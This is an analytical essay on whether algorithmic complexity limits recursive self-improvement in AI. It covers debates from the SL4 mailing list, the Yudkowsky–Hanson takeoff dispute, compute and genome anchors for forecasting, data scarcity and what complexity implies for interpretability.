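An early version of this argument appeared on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, posted on 15 June 2008, Mahoney (2008) listed arguments for and against self-improvement. One argument against it was that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can't output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity.

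Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* (3 November 2008) answered a version of the argument based on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program ever stops. A program that solves this problem for all programs up to some size must have about that much complexity itself. Supporters of the argument inferred that a closed system can't raise its own complexity, so an AI has to take in outside information to become more capable.

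Anton Troynikov later put the argument in terms of prediction, in a Twitter thread that *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes and answers. He defined intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions from the available information, and claimed that a more intelligent program must be more complex than a less intelligent one. To improve itself, a program would therefore have to output a program more complex than itself, which he considered a contradiction.

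### What a program can output

The inequality follows from the same kind of wrapper as the bound on a network's parameters. If we take the shortest program that does what p does and add a few fixed instructions for printing its output, we get a program of K(p) + c bits that prints q.

Without the constant, the claim is false. Peter de Blanc showed this on the mailing list in June 2008 with the example of a machine that builds copies of itself, each with a model number one higher than the last. It has infinitely many descendants, all different, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so eventually one of the descendants must build a machine more complex than itself.

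This kind of growth is very slow. The first machine and the number n specify the nth descendant, so a million generations add about 20 bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. Mahoney proved a similar logarithmic limit for programs that repeatedly improve themselves. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, infers from this limit that such programs could gain very little knowledge in practice. But a program can become much more skilled while adding few bits. The number of games AlphaZero played against itself takes fewer than 30 bits to write down, and those games turned a near-random player into one stronger than any human.

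K(p) has to cover everything p does, including writing q. Suppose a program answers every question with 0 but also stores a highly capable successor in its code, which it prints on request. Its predictions are trivial, but the whole program is at least as complex as the successor, up to a constant. The inequality may therefore not hold if we measure only the complexity of p's predictions.

Yudkowsky gives an example of a closed system whose output looks much more intricate than its program, although the inequality still holds. The program simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, one estimate of the number that have ever lived on Earth, and prints the one with the highest score. However elaborate that organism's biology is, its complexity is at most that of the program, plus a constant. If somebody interrupted the simulation to make a few million random changes, the output's complexity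 could rise by millions of bits, because an exact description would have to list those changes.

The inequality limits only increases in complexity. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) points out that a successor can be less complex than its predecessor, for example if it compactly represents information that the predecessor spread over several structures.

The mathematician John von Neumann thought that machines below a critical size could build only simpler machines, while larger ones could build machines more complex and capable than themselves. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates this threshold as the length of the shortest description of a machine that can reproduce itself. Von Neumann's view seems to contradict the argument above, but he had no exact definition of complexity. He considered an object complex if it could do difficult and involved things,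 and complexity in that sense can keep growing while Kolmogorov complexity hardly changes.

### Whether better prediction needs higher complexity

Better predictors are not always more complex. Attaching a gigabyte of recorded coin tosses to a program raises its complexity by about 8 billion bits without improving its predictions. A program that relies on several megabytes of wrong data is more complex than it would be without them, and it predicts worse.

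A better program can even be much shorter than a worse one. One reply to Troynikov compares two ways of predicting the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. Suppose the first program stores 100 measurements of the ball's height, taken a tenth of a second apart, and joins them with straight lines. At 32 bits each for the time and the height, the table takes 6,400 bits. The second program stores the starting height, the upward speed and the Moon's gravity, which take 96 bits, and a short formula for a parabola. The straight lines are off by up to 2 millimetres between measurements. If the measurements stop when the ball is at its highest point, 81 metres up, and the first program extends its last line, it will predict that the ball is still up there ten seconds later, when the ball has landed.

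Legg's theorem doesn't support the claim, because it shows only that high complexity is necessary for a particular guarantee, not that it is sufficient. Yudkowsky calls the step from "a solver for size N must have complexity N" to "more complexity means more solving power" a non sequitur. He expected most programs to solve far less than their complexity allows, and wrote that he would drop dead of shock if a Turing machine with 500 internal states solved the halting problem for all machines of up to 50 states.

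Yudkowsky's readers showed that such a machine exists. For any N, some machine with at most 3N + 6 states, or 156 for N = 50, is known to print a number at least as large as the longest running time of any N-state machine that halts. The solver needs only this machine and a simulator, which runs any given 50-state machine for the printed number of steps. If the 50-state machine hasn't stopped by then, it never will. Yudkowsky conceded the point, but added that no superintelligence could obtain this particular solver by a reliable method of reasoning. It would have the same difficulty as someone looking for the number h in Legg's predictor.

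Higher complexity becomes relevant if p is already the shortest program at its level of performance. Troynikov seems to have assumed this, since he described p1's complexity as the minimum for its level of intelligence. Let m(e) be the length of the shortest program with an error of at most e, and suppose K(p) = m(e). Any program with a smaller error also has an error of at most e, so its complexity is at least K(p).

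Even this isn't a contradiction, because q may be up to c bits more complex than p. To rule out a successor with a smaller error e′, the argument also needs

m(e′) > m(e) + c.

In other words, the improvement has to require more additional information than the constant allows.

A system that people have built is unlikely to be the shortest program that performs as well. Engineers can usually shrink a trained network several-fold with little loss of performance, which suggests that much of the information in it is unnecessary. By Chaitin's theorem, no fixed set of axioms can prove that a program longer than a few thousand bits is the shortest of its kind.

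Another reply is that the shortest program could improve while running. A short learner might train a network and use it to design a better one before making its first prediction. An observer would describe this as recursive self-improvement, but the whole process would still have the complexity of one short program.

### A civilisation in 400 bits

To show how much a closed system could achieve, Yudkowsky imagines that somebody with unlimited computing power writes a 400-bit program that simulates a universe. Life evolves there and develops science, and eventually a civilisation of superintelligences fills it. After a very long time, the program sends them a problem, with a warning that their universe will be destroyed if they get it wrong.

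Everything the civilisation has discovered by theory or experiment follows from the program, so its whole history has a complexity of about 400 bits. The programmer is far more complex, since specifying one particular human brain takes many more bits. Yet nobody would expect the programmer to be better than the civilisation at solving the problem.

Yudkowsky attributes the civilisation's mathematical ability to induction. Natural selection kept what worked and so produced minds that generalise from experience. These minds then used experience to improve their methods of generalising. He thinks human mathematics developed in the same way, in a universe that seems just as closed.

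The figure of 400 bits is a guess. Readers objected that a universe like ours might need a long description of its starting state, and that true quantum randomness would keep adding information. But the argument would work equally well with a one-megabyte program. A more important limitation is that the example assumes unlimited computing power, so it refutes a claim of impossibility without showing how anyone could build such a system.

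Even so, Yudkowsky accepts that a self-improving mind without senses shouldn't be able to work out the Busy Beaver number for n = 100. This is the largest number of steps that a 100-state Turing machine can take before halting, starting from a blank tape. He thinks that if arguments about closed systems establish anything, it is a limit of this kind, which is far above anything people can do.

He also doubts that opening the system to outside input would help much with mathematics. Looking at the stars tells an observer where in the universe it is, but a closed system with enough memory can list every possible sensory experience up to a certain length and work out how it would react to each. If a proof written in the sky would convince it, the same proof on its list would too. A light in the sky that flashed correct answers to the halting problem would supply something new, but the system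 would have to trust the light because it could not check every answer.

Some readers thought this claim was too strong. A system could query such a light to learn whether a theorem has a proof and what each bit of the proof is, then check the proof. Finding the same proof alone might take exponentially longer. Yudkowsky replied that he had assumed unlimited computing power. Real systems have much less, so they can use a library of proofs to learn mathematics they could never have worked out in time.

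### Systems that observe the world

An AI system that reads, takes measurements or runs experiments isn't closed. A program that reproduces its successor now needs the observations as well, so the inequality becomes

K(q) ≤ K(p) + K(observations) + c.

If a one-megabyte program records a terabyte of incompressible measurements, the ceiling on its successor's complexity rises about a millionfold. In a reply on the same mailing list, McCabe (2008) gave the general rule for programs with input and called the whole issue moot, because any real device receives hugely complex input. Evolution and a child's learning also take in information from their surroundings, and one of the replies to Troynikov objects that his argument would prove both impossible.

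Mahoney tried to keep the argument relevant by restricting what counts as self-improvement. In September 2008, he agreed with Denis (2008), another member of the list, that there is no real distinction between code and data. A program that rewrites its own code is equivalent to a fixed program that treats the code as data. Mahoney suggested that recursive self-improvement is distinguished by using no outside information that was unavailable at the start. He therefore excluded machine learning, human education and evolution.

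Under this definition, the inequality holds, but it no longer covers the systems that people want to forecast. An AI that learns from new books and experiments could become far more capable without improving itself in Mahoney's sense.

Whether the program has "grown" also depends on how we count the data. Suppose p reads a corpus D and then writes q. K(q) can exceed K(p) by as much as K(D), apart from the constant. If D comes for free, however, the closed-system limit returns:

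K(q | D) ≤ K(p | D) + c.

Given the corpus, q contains almost no information that p did not, but q may immediately answer questions that p could answer only after years of reading.

The same reasoning applies to experiments. If a program compares two designs by training small networks on data it already has, the code, the data and the seed determine the result, apart from hardware noise. The result adds almost nothing to K(observations), even if the experiment costs a million dollars. But measuring the strength of a new alloy can add a fact about the world. Much machine-learning research consists of the first kind of experiment, so a research program could make progress for a long time with little new outside information.

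Byrnes accepts one part of Troynikov's argument, that nobody can learn certain facts about the world without observation. Building a more intelligent successor doesn't change this. If somebody tosses a coin and hides the result, an AI can't find out how it landed by redesigning itself.

He replies that an AI has a lot of room for improvement without such facts:

- It has not drawn every inference from what it knows. An AI that has the axioms of mathematics doesn't immediately prove every theorem.
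- It has not read or watched everything available. When he wrote, Byrnes believed that no AI had watched all 100,000 years of video on YouTube.
- It could run faster, for example after rewriting its low-level code.
- It could run as a million cooperating copies, which might do many jobs and start many projects at once.

Watching the videos requires an open system, but the other improvements are possible in a closed one. Copying is a particularly clear case, because specifying a million copies takes only about 20 bits more than specifying one. McCabe similarly pointed out that a billion PCs aren't much more complex than one, but are much more useful.

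Byrnes's list shows that there is room for improvement, but not how much of it an AI could use. A million copies may interfere with each other, and faster code doesn't help a researcher who has to wait for a laboratory result. These are practical questions about the returns on additional effort, which Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure.

### Other limits on self-improvement

Yampolskiy's survey covers many limits that don't depend on the size of the training data. Physics restricts how much any computer can calculate. Some problems leave no room for improvement, such as checkers, for which researchers have found perfect play. Other problems can't be solved at any level of intelligence.

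He also includes a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program R can't solve a problem, rewrites itself and then solves it. R did the rewriting, so R could solve the problem after all. Byrnes accepts that, in a sense, a builder does whatever its successor does, by building it. But the argument ignores the time and effort the building takes. The proof rules out only a program that solves a problem it could never have solved by any means, and self-improvement doesn't require that.

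Recognising an improvement is a more serious difficulty. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as being highly intelligent. Even for two particular programs, it may be unclear which is more intelligent if one is better at chess and the other at poker. By Löb's theorem, a sufficiently powerful, consistent formal system can't prove that everything it proves is true. A program that requires such a proof before trusting a successor's reasoning may therefore have to reject a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

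*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about programs that repeatedly propose and approve their own updates. No method can guarantee both reliability and progress in every case if evaluations are unlimited, but designers can recover such guarantees by limiting the system to a finite set of proposals and bounded evaluations. For example, a program can run ten versions of itself on a fixed set of tasks, with a time limit, and keep the best. This shows which version is best on those tasks, but not on others.

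Self-improvement can also stall or introduce errors. Yampolskiy describes a program that makes other programs faster and is then applied to itself. It might become 20 per cent faster the first time, 3 per cent faster the second, and soon no faster. Small errors that are harmless at first may accumulate over generations until the system malfunctions or evaluates its successors incorrectly.

Language models that train on their own output face a related danger. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model degenerates if it keeps learning to match its own distribution of text while the outside signal fades. The result concerns this way of training. According to the paper, systems that have a continuing outside check, or that search for the mechanisms behind their data, should behave differently.

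Yampolskiy left open whether a system can improve itself in isolation or needs the internet, people or other AI systems. In his view, no one had proved that self-improvement is possible, but current systems were probably very far from the ultimate limits. Self-improvement that eventually stops could therefore still produce something that looks like superintelligence to us.

### AI research by AI systems

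By 2026, AI systems were doing a substantial part of the work of building their successors, and the companies where they did it are clearly open systems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

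Whether this is recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, observed in July that some people use the term whenever a model's abilities help to improve models, while others require this feedback to reach a certain strength. Mahoney's definition would exclude this process, because the company's researchers contribute ideas and judgements, and new models can learn from new data. Because of these outside contributions, the complexity of the current Claude also sets no useful upper limit on the complexity of the next one.

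The share of work that Claude leads does not measure how much faster research has become. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined this acceleration with access to internal information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

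## How the choice changes forecasts about general AI

Estimates of how complex a general AI must be range from a few kilobytes to many terabytes, mostly because people count different things. Each way of counting has its own forecasts:

| What people count | Estimate for general AI | Question it answers | Forecast that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | kilobytes to megabytes | How long is the program that learns? | A few insights could cause a sudden takeoff |
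| Human genome | at most about 750 MB | How much inborn design does a human learner have? | The computing power, and so the date, that general AI requires |
| Parameters | tens of gigabytes to terabytes | How much information does the finished system hold? | Progress will be gradual because content accumulates slowly; capable AI will be hard to understand |
| Code and training data | terabytes | How much material went into the system? | A shortage of text will slow progress |

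The genome's size is an upper bound for one natural design, and the other figures are guesses or the sizes of existing systems, so none of them measures the complexity of the simplest possible general AI.

### Content, architecture and the speed of takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued from 2008 to 2013 about how long takeoff would last. Yudkowsky expected a single system to pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or even hours. He thought that about ten design insights, or perhaps only one or two important ones, separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI. He also thought that a desktop computer from 2008 could probably run a mind as capable as a human's.

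Hanson thought powerful insights about architecture were rare. He also thought that most useful tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community, and that human power comes mainly from accumulated content. He argued that if somebody improved the brains of a group of people and left them isolated in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them because we have so much more to build on. Yudkowsky replied that humans overtook animals that had a head start of millions of years, and that architecture made the difference.

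*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) compared the debate's testable predictions with later events and judged that Hanson had done a little better. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, a database of hand-entered facts that Hanson had called promising but that today's leading systems don't use. Hanson was right that AI architectures would become more alike, so that improvements would spread between projects, and that enormous computing power would matter. Some readers disagreed with parts of this scoring. One pointed out that language models still can't share what they have learned, except by training on each other's outputs, and that companies mostly retrain from scratch.

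The essay leaves open whether human content matters more than architecture. AlphaGo Zero supports Yudkowsky, because it played better without human Go knowledge. DeepMind's StarCraft II agent supports Hanson, because it began by imitating human players, as does GPT-4, which learned from a large share of everything people have written. The essay is wrong to also count OpenAI's Dota 2 agents on Hanson's side, because they learned by self-play, with some hand-written rules.

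Both men were partly right about language models. Hanson was right that a general system would need a vast amount of content, and Yudkowsky was right that nobody would have to enter it by hand. That makes the need for content weaker evidence that progress will be gradual, because a network can process in months a training corpus that people took centuries to write.

Byrnes made a more general version of this point in 2020, when he argued that knowing where the complexity lies doesn't settle how fast takeoff will be:

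| Where most of the complexity lies | How takeoff could be fast | How takeoff could be slow |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The system works badly until all its pieces are in place | Each new piece helps a little |
| Learned content | The AI absorbs 50 million books and 100,000 years of video in a day | The algorithm barely runs on the fastest computers and slows down as it learns |

If content counts towards complexity, the speed of a takeoff depends largely on the available computing power. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, which argues that a sudden takeoff is unlikely, estimates that all the world's high-end AI chips together could do about 10^26 operations per day. At that rate, they could have repeated Apertus's training run in about an hour and a half. But it also estimates that training a human-level system takes between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, and that each further step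 in ability takes perhaps ten times more. If the higher figure is right, an AI that controlled all those chips would need a day to retrain at its own level and perhaps ten days to reach the next. The chip count is several years old, so these times would be shorter now, but the reasoning still applies.

Byrnes expects a fast takeoff. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core, because the brain's design fits into the genome, and that language models lack this core. He thinks that once somebody finds it, getting from an unimpressive prototype to superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, and one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system. *Contra Yudkowsky* replies that evolution and human researchers have both searched widely and arrived at similar solutions, so there is probably no far more efficient design left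 to find.

The genome supports Byrnes's claim about the size of the design, but not his figure of 30 person-years, because a short design can still be hard to find and hard to get working. He answers that simple ideas sometimes come late, as wheels on suitcases did, but this shows only that a late breakthrough is possible, not that it is likely. His premise that language models will never become superintelligent has also become harder to defend since Claude began leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development.

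Counting the data therefore changes the estimated size of a general AI by a factor of a million or more, but it doesn't by itself make a fast or slow takeoff more likely. If general AI needs terabytes of content, it matters whether that content already exists in a usable form and how long a system needs to process it.

### Large gains from small changes

Researchers usually measure progress in AI methods by how much less computing power a newer system needs to match an older one. A method that needs a third as much makes training three times as efficient. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put the results of many tests on one scale to compare models that had never been given the same test. They estimated that efficiency rises about sixfold per year.

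Other estimates vary widely. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of tenfold per year, with an 80 per cent range of 2- to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets 16- to 60-fold per year by looking only at the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing. It compares this with an older figure of about threefold, which covers only the first stage of training and the years from 2012 to 2023.

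AI companies also say that methods matter a great deal. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He added that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Some of these gains needed almost no new code. In 2020, a paper with Kaplan as first author recommended that developers with a larger budget spend most of it on a larger network and only a little on more text. Under this rule, the number of parameters grows with the 0.73 power of the computing budget and the number of tokens with the 0.27 power. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that both should grow at about the same rate. Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the scaling law lets us estimate how much the correction is worth, starting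 from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens:

| | GPT-3 | 100 times GPT-3's computing |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens under the 2020 rule | 175 billion, 300 billion | 5.0 trillion, 1.0 trillion |
| Cheapest combination with the same loss | 41 billion, 780 billion | 250 billion, 4.3 trillion |
| Saving in computing | 1.6-fold | 4.9-fold |

A programmer can make this change by replacing two numbers in a settings file. To two significant figures, the new numbers take a couple of dozen bits, so the complexity of the training code hardly changes. At the larger scale, they reduce the computation needed by about 80 per cent. A careless edit of the same length could make the run fail. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how useful a piece of code is from its length. Hoffmann and colleagues needed over 400 training runs to find the two numbers.

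The saving in the table also grows with scale. Epoch AI describes the same pattern for the transformer, which replaced an older kind of network, the LSTM. In one set of experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a factor of over 20,000, although the experiments stopped far below that scale. Most of this factor comes from the transformer itself and the corrected balance between parameters and text.

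If the benefit of better methods depends on scale, Kaplan's statement is easier to reconcile with the 2023 verdict for Hanson, though only partly. Methods may account for most of the recent gains, as Yudkowsky expected, but some of the best methods would have looked unremarkable on a desktop computer. This dependence also matters for takeoff, because AI researchers who invent better methods without getting more chips might miss much of the benefit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this objection but considers it weak. He guesses that companies measure progress every few months, and computing budgets don't grow enough in that time to distort the result much. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

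The usual measurements of algorithmic progress can't separate better algorithms from better data, so rapid progress doesn't show that only the code matters. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of the gain. It gives an example of distillation, in which a small language model kept 97 per cent of a larger one's ability after training with 3 per cent of the computing. An improvement of this kind would add little to a count of the code, but it works only because the small model gets information that the larger one has already learned from a corpus.

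### The genome anchor

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra based the estimate on several comparisons with biology, which the report called anchors. One of them was the genome anchor, which works as follows:

1. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, so assume a network with about 750 million parameters.
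2. Assume that running the network takes as much computing as a human brain, roughly 10^15 operations per second.
3. Use trends in machine learning to estimate how many training examples a network with that many parameters needs.
4. Multiply by the time each example takes. This time is long, because evolution finds out how good a genome is only after the organism has lived for years.

The central result was about 10^33 operations. Round numbers give a similar total. Multiplying 750 million parameters by 20 examples per parameter, 32 million seconds (one year) per example and 10^15 operations per second gives about 5 × 10^32 operations.

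The genome anchor treats the genome as a set of learned parameters, with evolution as the training run. Such a network would be odd by today's standards, because it would have few parameters but do an enormous amount of computation with each one. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 10 per cent. The anchors together gave a median date of about 2050, which Cotra revised to 2040 in 2022.

In raw computing power, current models are far short of the anchor of 10^33 operations. The highest estimate for any model in Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database, is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for GPT-6 Astra, or about a millionth of the anchor. The computing behind notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold per year since 2010, and at that rate it would take another nine or ten years to close the gap.

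But Cotra's figure assumed the methods of 2020, so we should also count six years of gains in efficiency. The result depends almost entirely on the rate:

| Assumed gain in efficiency | Gain over six years | GPT-6 Astra in 2020 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two to three years (Cotra in 2020) | 4 to 8 | about 4 to 8 × 10^27 |
| 3-fold per year | 730 | 7 × 10^29 |
| 6-fold per year | 47,000 | 4 × 10^31 |
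| 10-fold per year | 1 million | 9 × 10^32 |

If efficiency has improved tenfold per year, GPT-6 Astra has practically reached the genome anchor, but at the rate Cotra assumed, it is still more than 100,000 times too small. Compounding any of these rates over six years is risky, because they come from different periods and gains that depend on scale don't simply multiply. Even so, the table shows that uncertainty about efficiency matters far more than the exact size of the genome. If only a tenth of the genome were relevant to the brain, the anchor would fall by a factor of ten, whereas changing the yearly gain from threefold to tenfold makes a more than thousandfold difference over six years.

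Cotra now relies on more direct evidence. After reading METR's report on Anthropic, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 2026) that AI had probably already doubled the company's rate of progress from the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The essay adds that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's evidence was mixed, and naive extrapolations often fail, but the 2050 median now looks much too late.

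The genome anchor would give a later forecast if it counted what a person learns instead of what a person inherits. Byrnes's limits for an adult brain were 100 billion to a trillion bits. At 2 bits per parameter, storing that much takes 50 to 500 billion parameters, roughly 70 to 700 times as many as the anchor assumes. If the number of examples grows in proportion, so does the computing. At 4.3-fold growth per year, this would delay the forecast by three to four and a half years.

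However, a network that learns during its lifetime doesn't have to wait years for feedback. A language model, for example, gets feedback immediately after predicting each token. If an example takes one second instead of one year, the requirement falls by a factor of 32 million, which far outweighs the additional parameters. Cotra covered this possibility with separate anchors based on neural networks. Counting the data would therefore change the genome anchor's forecast, mainly by changing what we regard as the training process. The larger number of bits would have a much smaller effect.

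### Running out of text

If a general AI needs a large corpus, a shortage of text could delay it. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI published the best-known estimate of the supply, in *Will we run out of data?* They estimated how much public text people had written, subtracted low-quality text, and allowed for training on the same text several times. This gave about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to start using the entire stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

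Apertus's 15 trillion tokens are 5 per cent of this stock. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, which would be 12 per cent if all of them were human text. But Alibaba had used earlier Qwen models to generate trillions of those tokens as textbooks, questions and answers, and code.

The scaling law suggests that training on the rest of the stock would improve a model like Apertus only slightly. With 300 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, the information it absorbed would rise from 49 gigabytes to about 330, but its loss would fall by only 0.02 nats per token, or about 1 per cent. This is a long extrapolation from smaller runs, and a larger network might make better use of the text. The model could also improve a lot in rare subjects, perhaps enough for a chemist to notice, with little effect on its average loss.

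Recent progress has not shown the slowdown we would expect from a shortage of human text. In November 2026, OpenAI published results for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen in training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the average loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, seven times as fast. The supply of human text can't have grown sevenfold in that time. Better methods, more computing and better-chosen or synthetic data could all have contributed, but the published figures don't separate their effects. Companies also train heavily on code, so progress on other kinds of text may have been slower.

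Synthetic data can't supply facts that nobody has recorded, since it adds little information beyond what the original model and the checker already contain. But it can make existing material easier for a new model to learn, for example by expanding a terse proof into worked steps. Developers now pay a lot for such material. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including the environments in which models practise tasks and receive rewards.

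Reinforcement learning has weakened the connection between what a model learns from text and how capable it is. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss after training on text. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general scale of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A forecast based only on the size of the corpus would have missed most of that improvement.

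People also learn from far fewer words than language models do. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for models that learn from little data, estimate that a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words. Apertus was trained on about 100,000 times as many. Children also learn by seeing, touching and moving, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it shows that a general learner doesn't need trillions of words. If researchers find a similarly efficient algorithm, the stock of text will stop being a serious limit.

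The forecast about text depends more than the others on whether we count the data. Someone who counts only the code has no reason to expect a shortage of text to matter in the long run, because a good enough learner could use other experience, while someone who counts the data should expect progress to slow if useful new information runs out. Developers have so far found enough ways around the limit on text that 300 trillion tokens looks like a poor guide to when progress will slow.

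### Whether capable AI must be hard to understand

Some people conclude from Legg's theorem that AI will become more complicated, and therefore harder to interpret, as it improves. They reason that a program must itself be complex to learn complex sequences. This matters for safety because researchers want to check what a system is doing before they trust it with important work.

The theorem doesn't support the first step, because the minimum complexity it sets applies only to predictors with a guarantee that no practical system comes close to meeting. A system can get better at medicine or programming without getting any closer to that guarantee, and can even become simpler, for example when a formula replaces a table of measurements.

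There is better evidence for the weaker claim that a practical system has to learn millions of facts. As Lillicrap and Kording pointed out, most of the information in a working system comes from a complicated world. Programmers can't write down that many facts by hand in any readable way. Even by the lower estimates of its size, the resulting system is too large for one person to read.

But a large amount of information can still be easy to understand. A national telephone directory may contain a gigabyte, yet anybody can look up a number and see why the answer is correct. If most of a model's bits store separate facts, as the experiments with coarse rounding suggest, then researchers might understand how it reasons without reading all those facts. They would still have to find the relevant parts, which nobody can yet do reliably for a whole model.

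Short programs can also be extremely hard to understand. The table of rules for a Turing machine with five states and two symbols takes about 44 bits, less than six characters of text. Some of these machines behave so intricately that it took until the 2020s to prove that they never stop. An AI with a short description could be just as opaque, especially if it had to run a long time before it did anything useful.

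The same problem affects explaining a trained model by its training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the source of modern AI's abilities as "a much simpler and less interpretable process" than ordinary software design: training a compressor on a very large corpus. Given the corpus, the training code and seed briefly and accurately describe where the model came from, but they would not help a doctor understand why the model recommended a particular drug.

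Counting the training data therefore changes the numbers in this argument but not how hard the model is to interpret. The system looks easy to interpret if only the code is counted and impossible if the corpus is included, but researchers have to examine the same parameters either way. Better predictors of the difficulty would be how a model organises its information, how much computation it does between question and answer, and whether researchers can check a claim about one part without understanding the rest.
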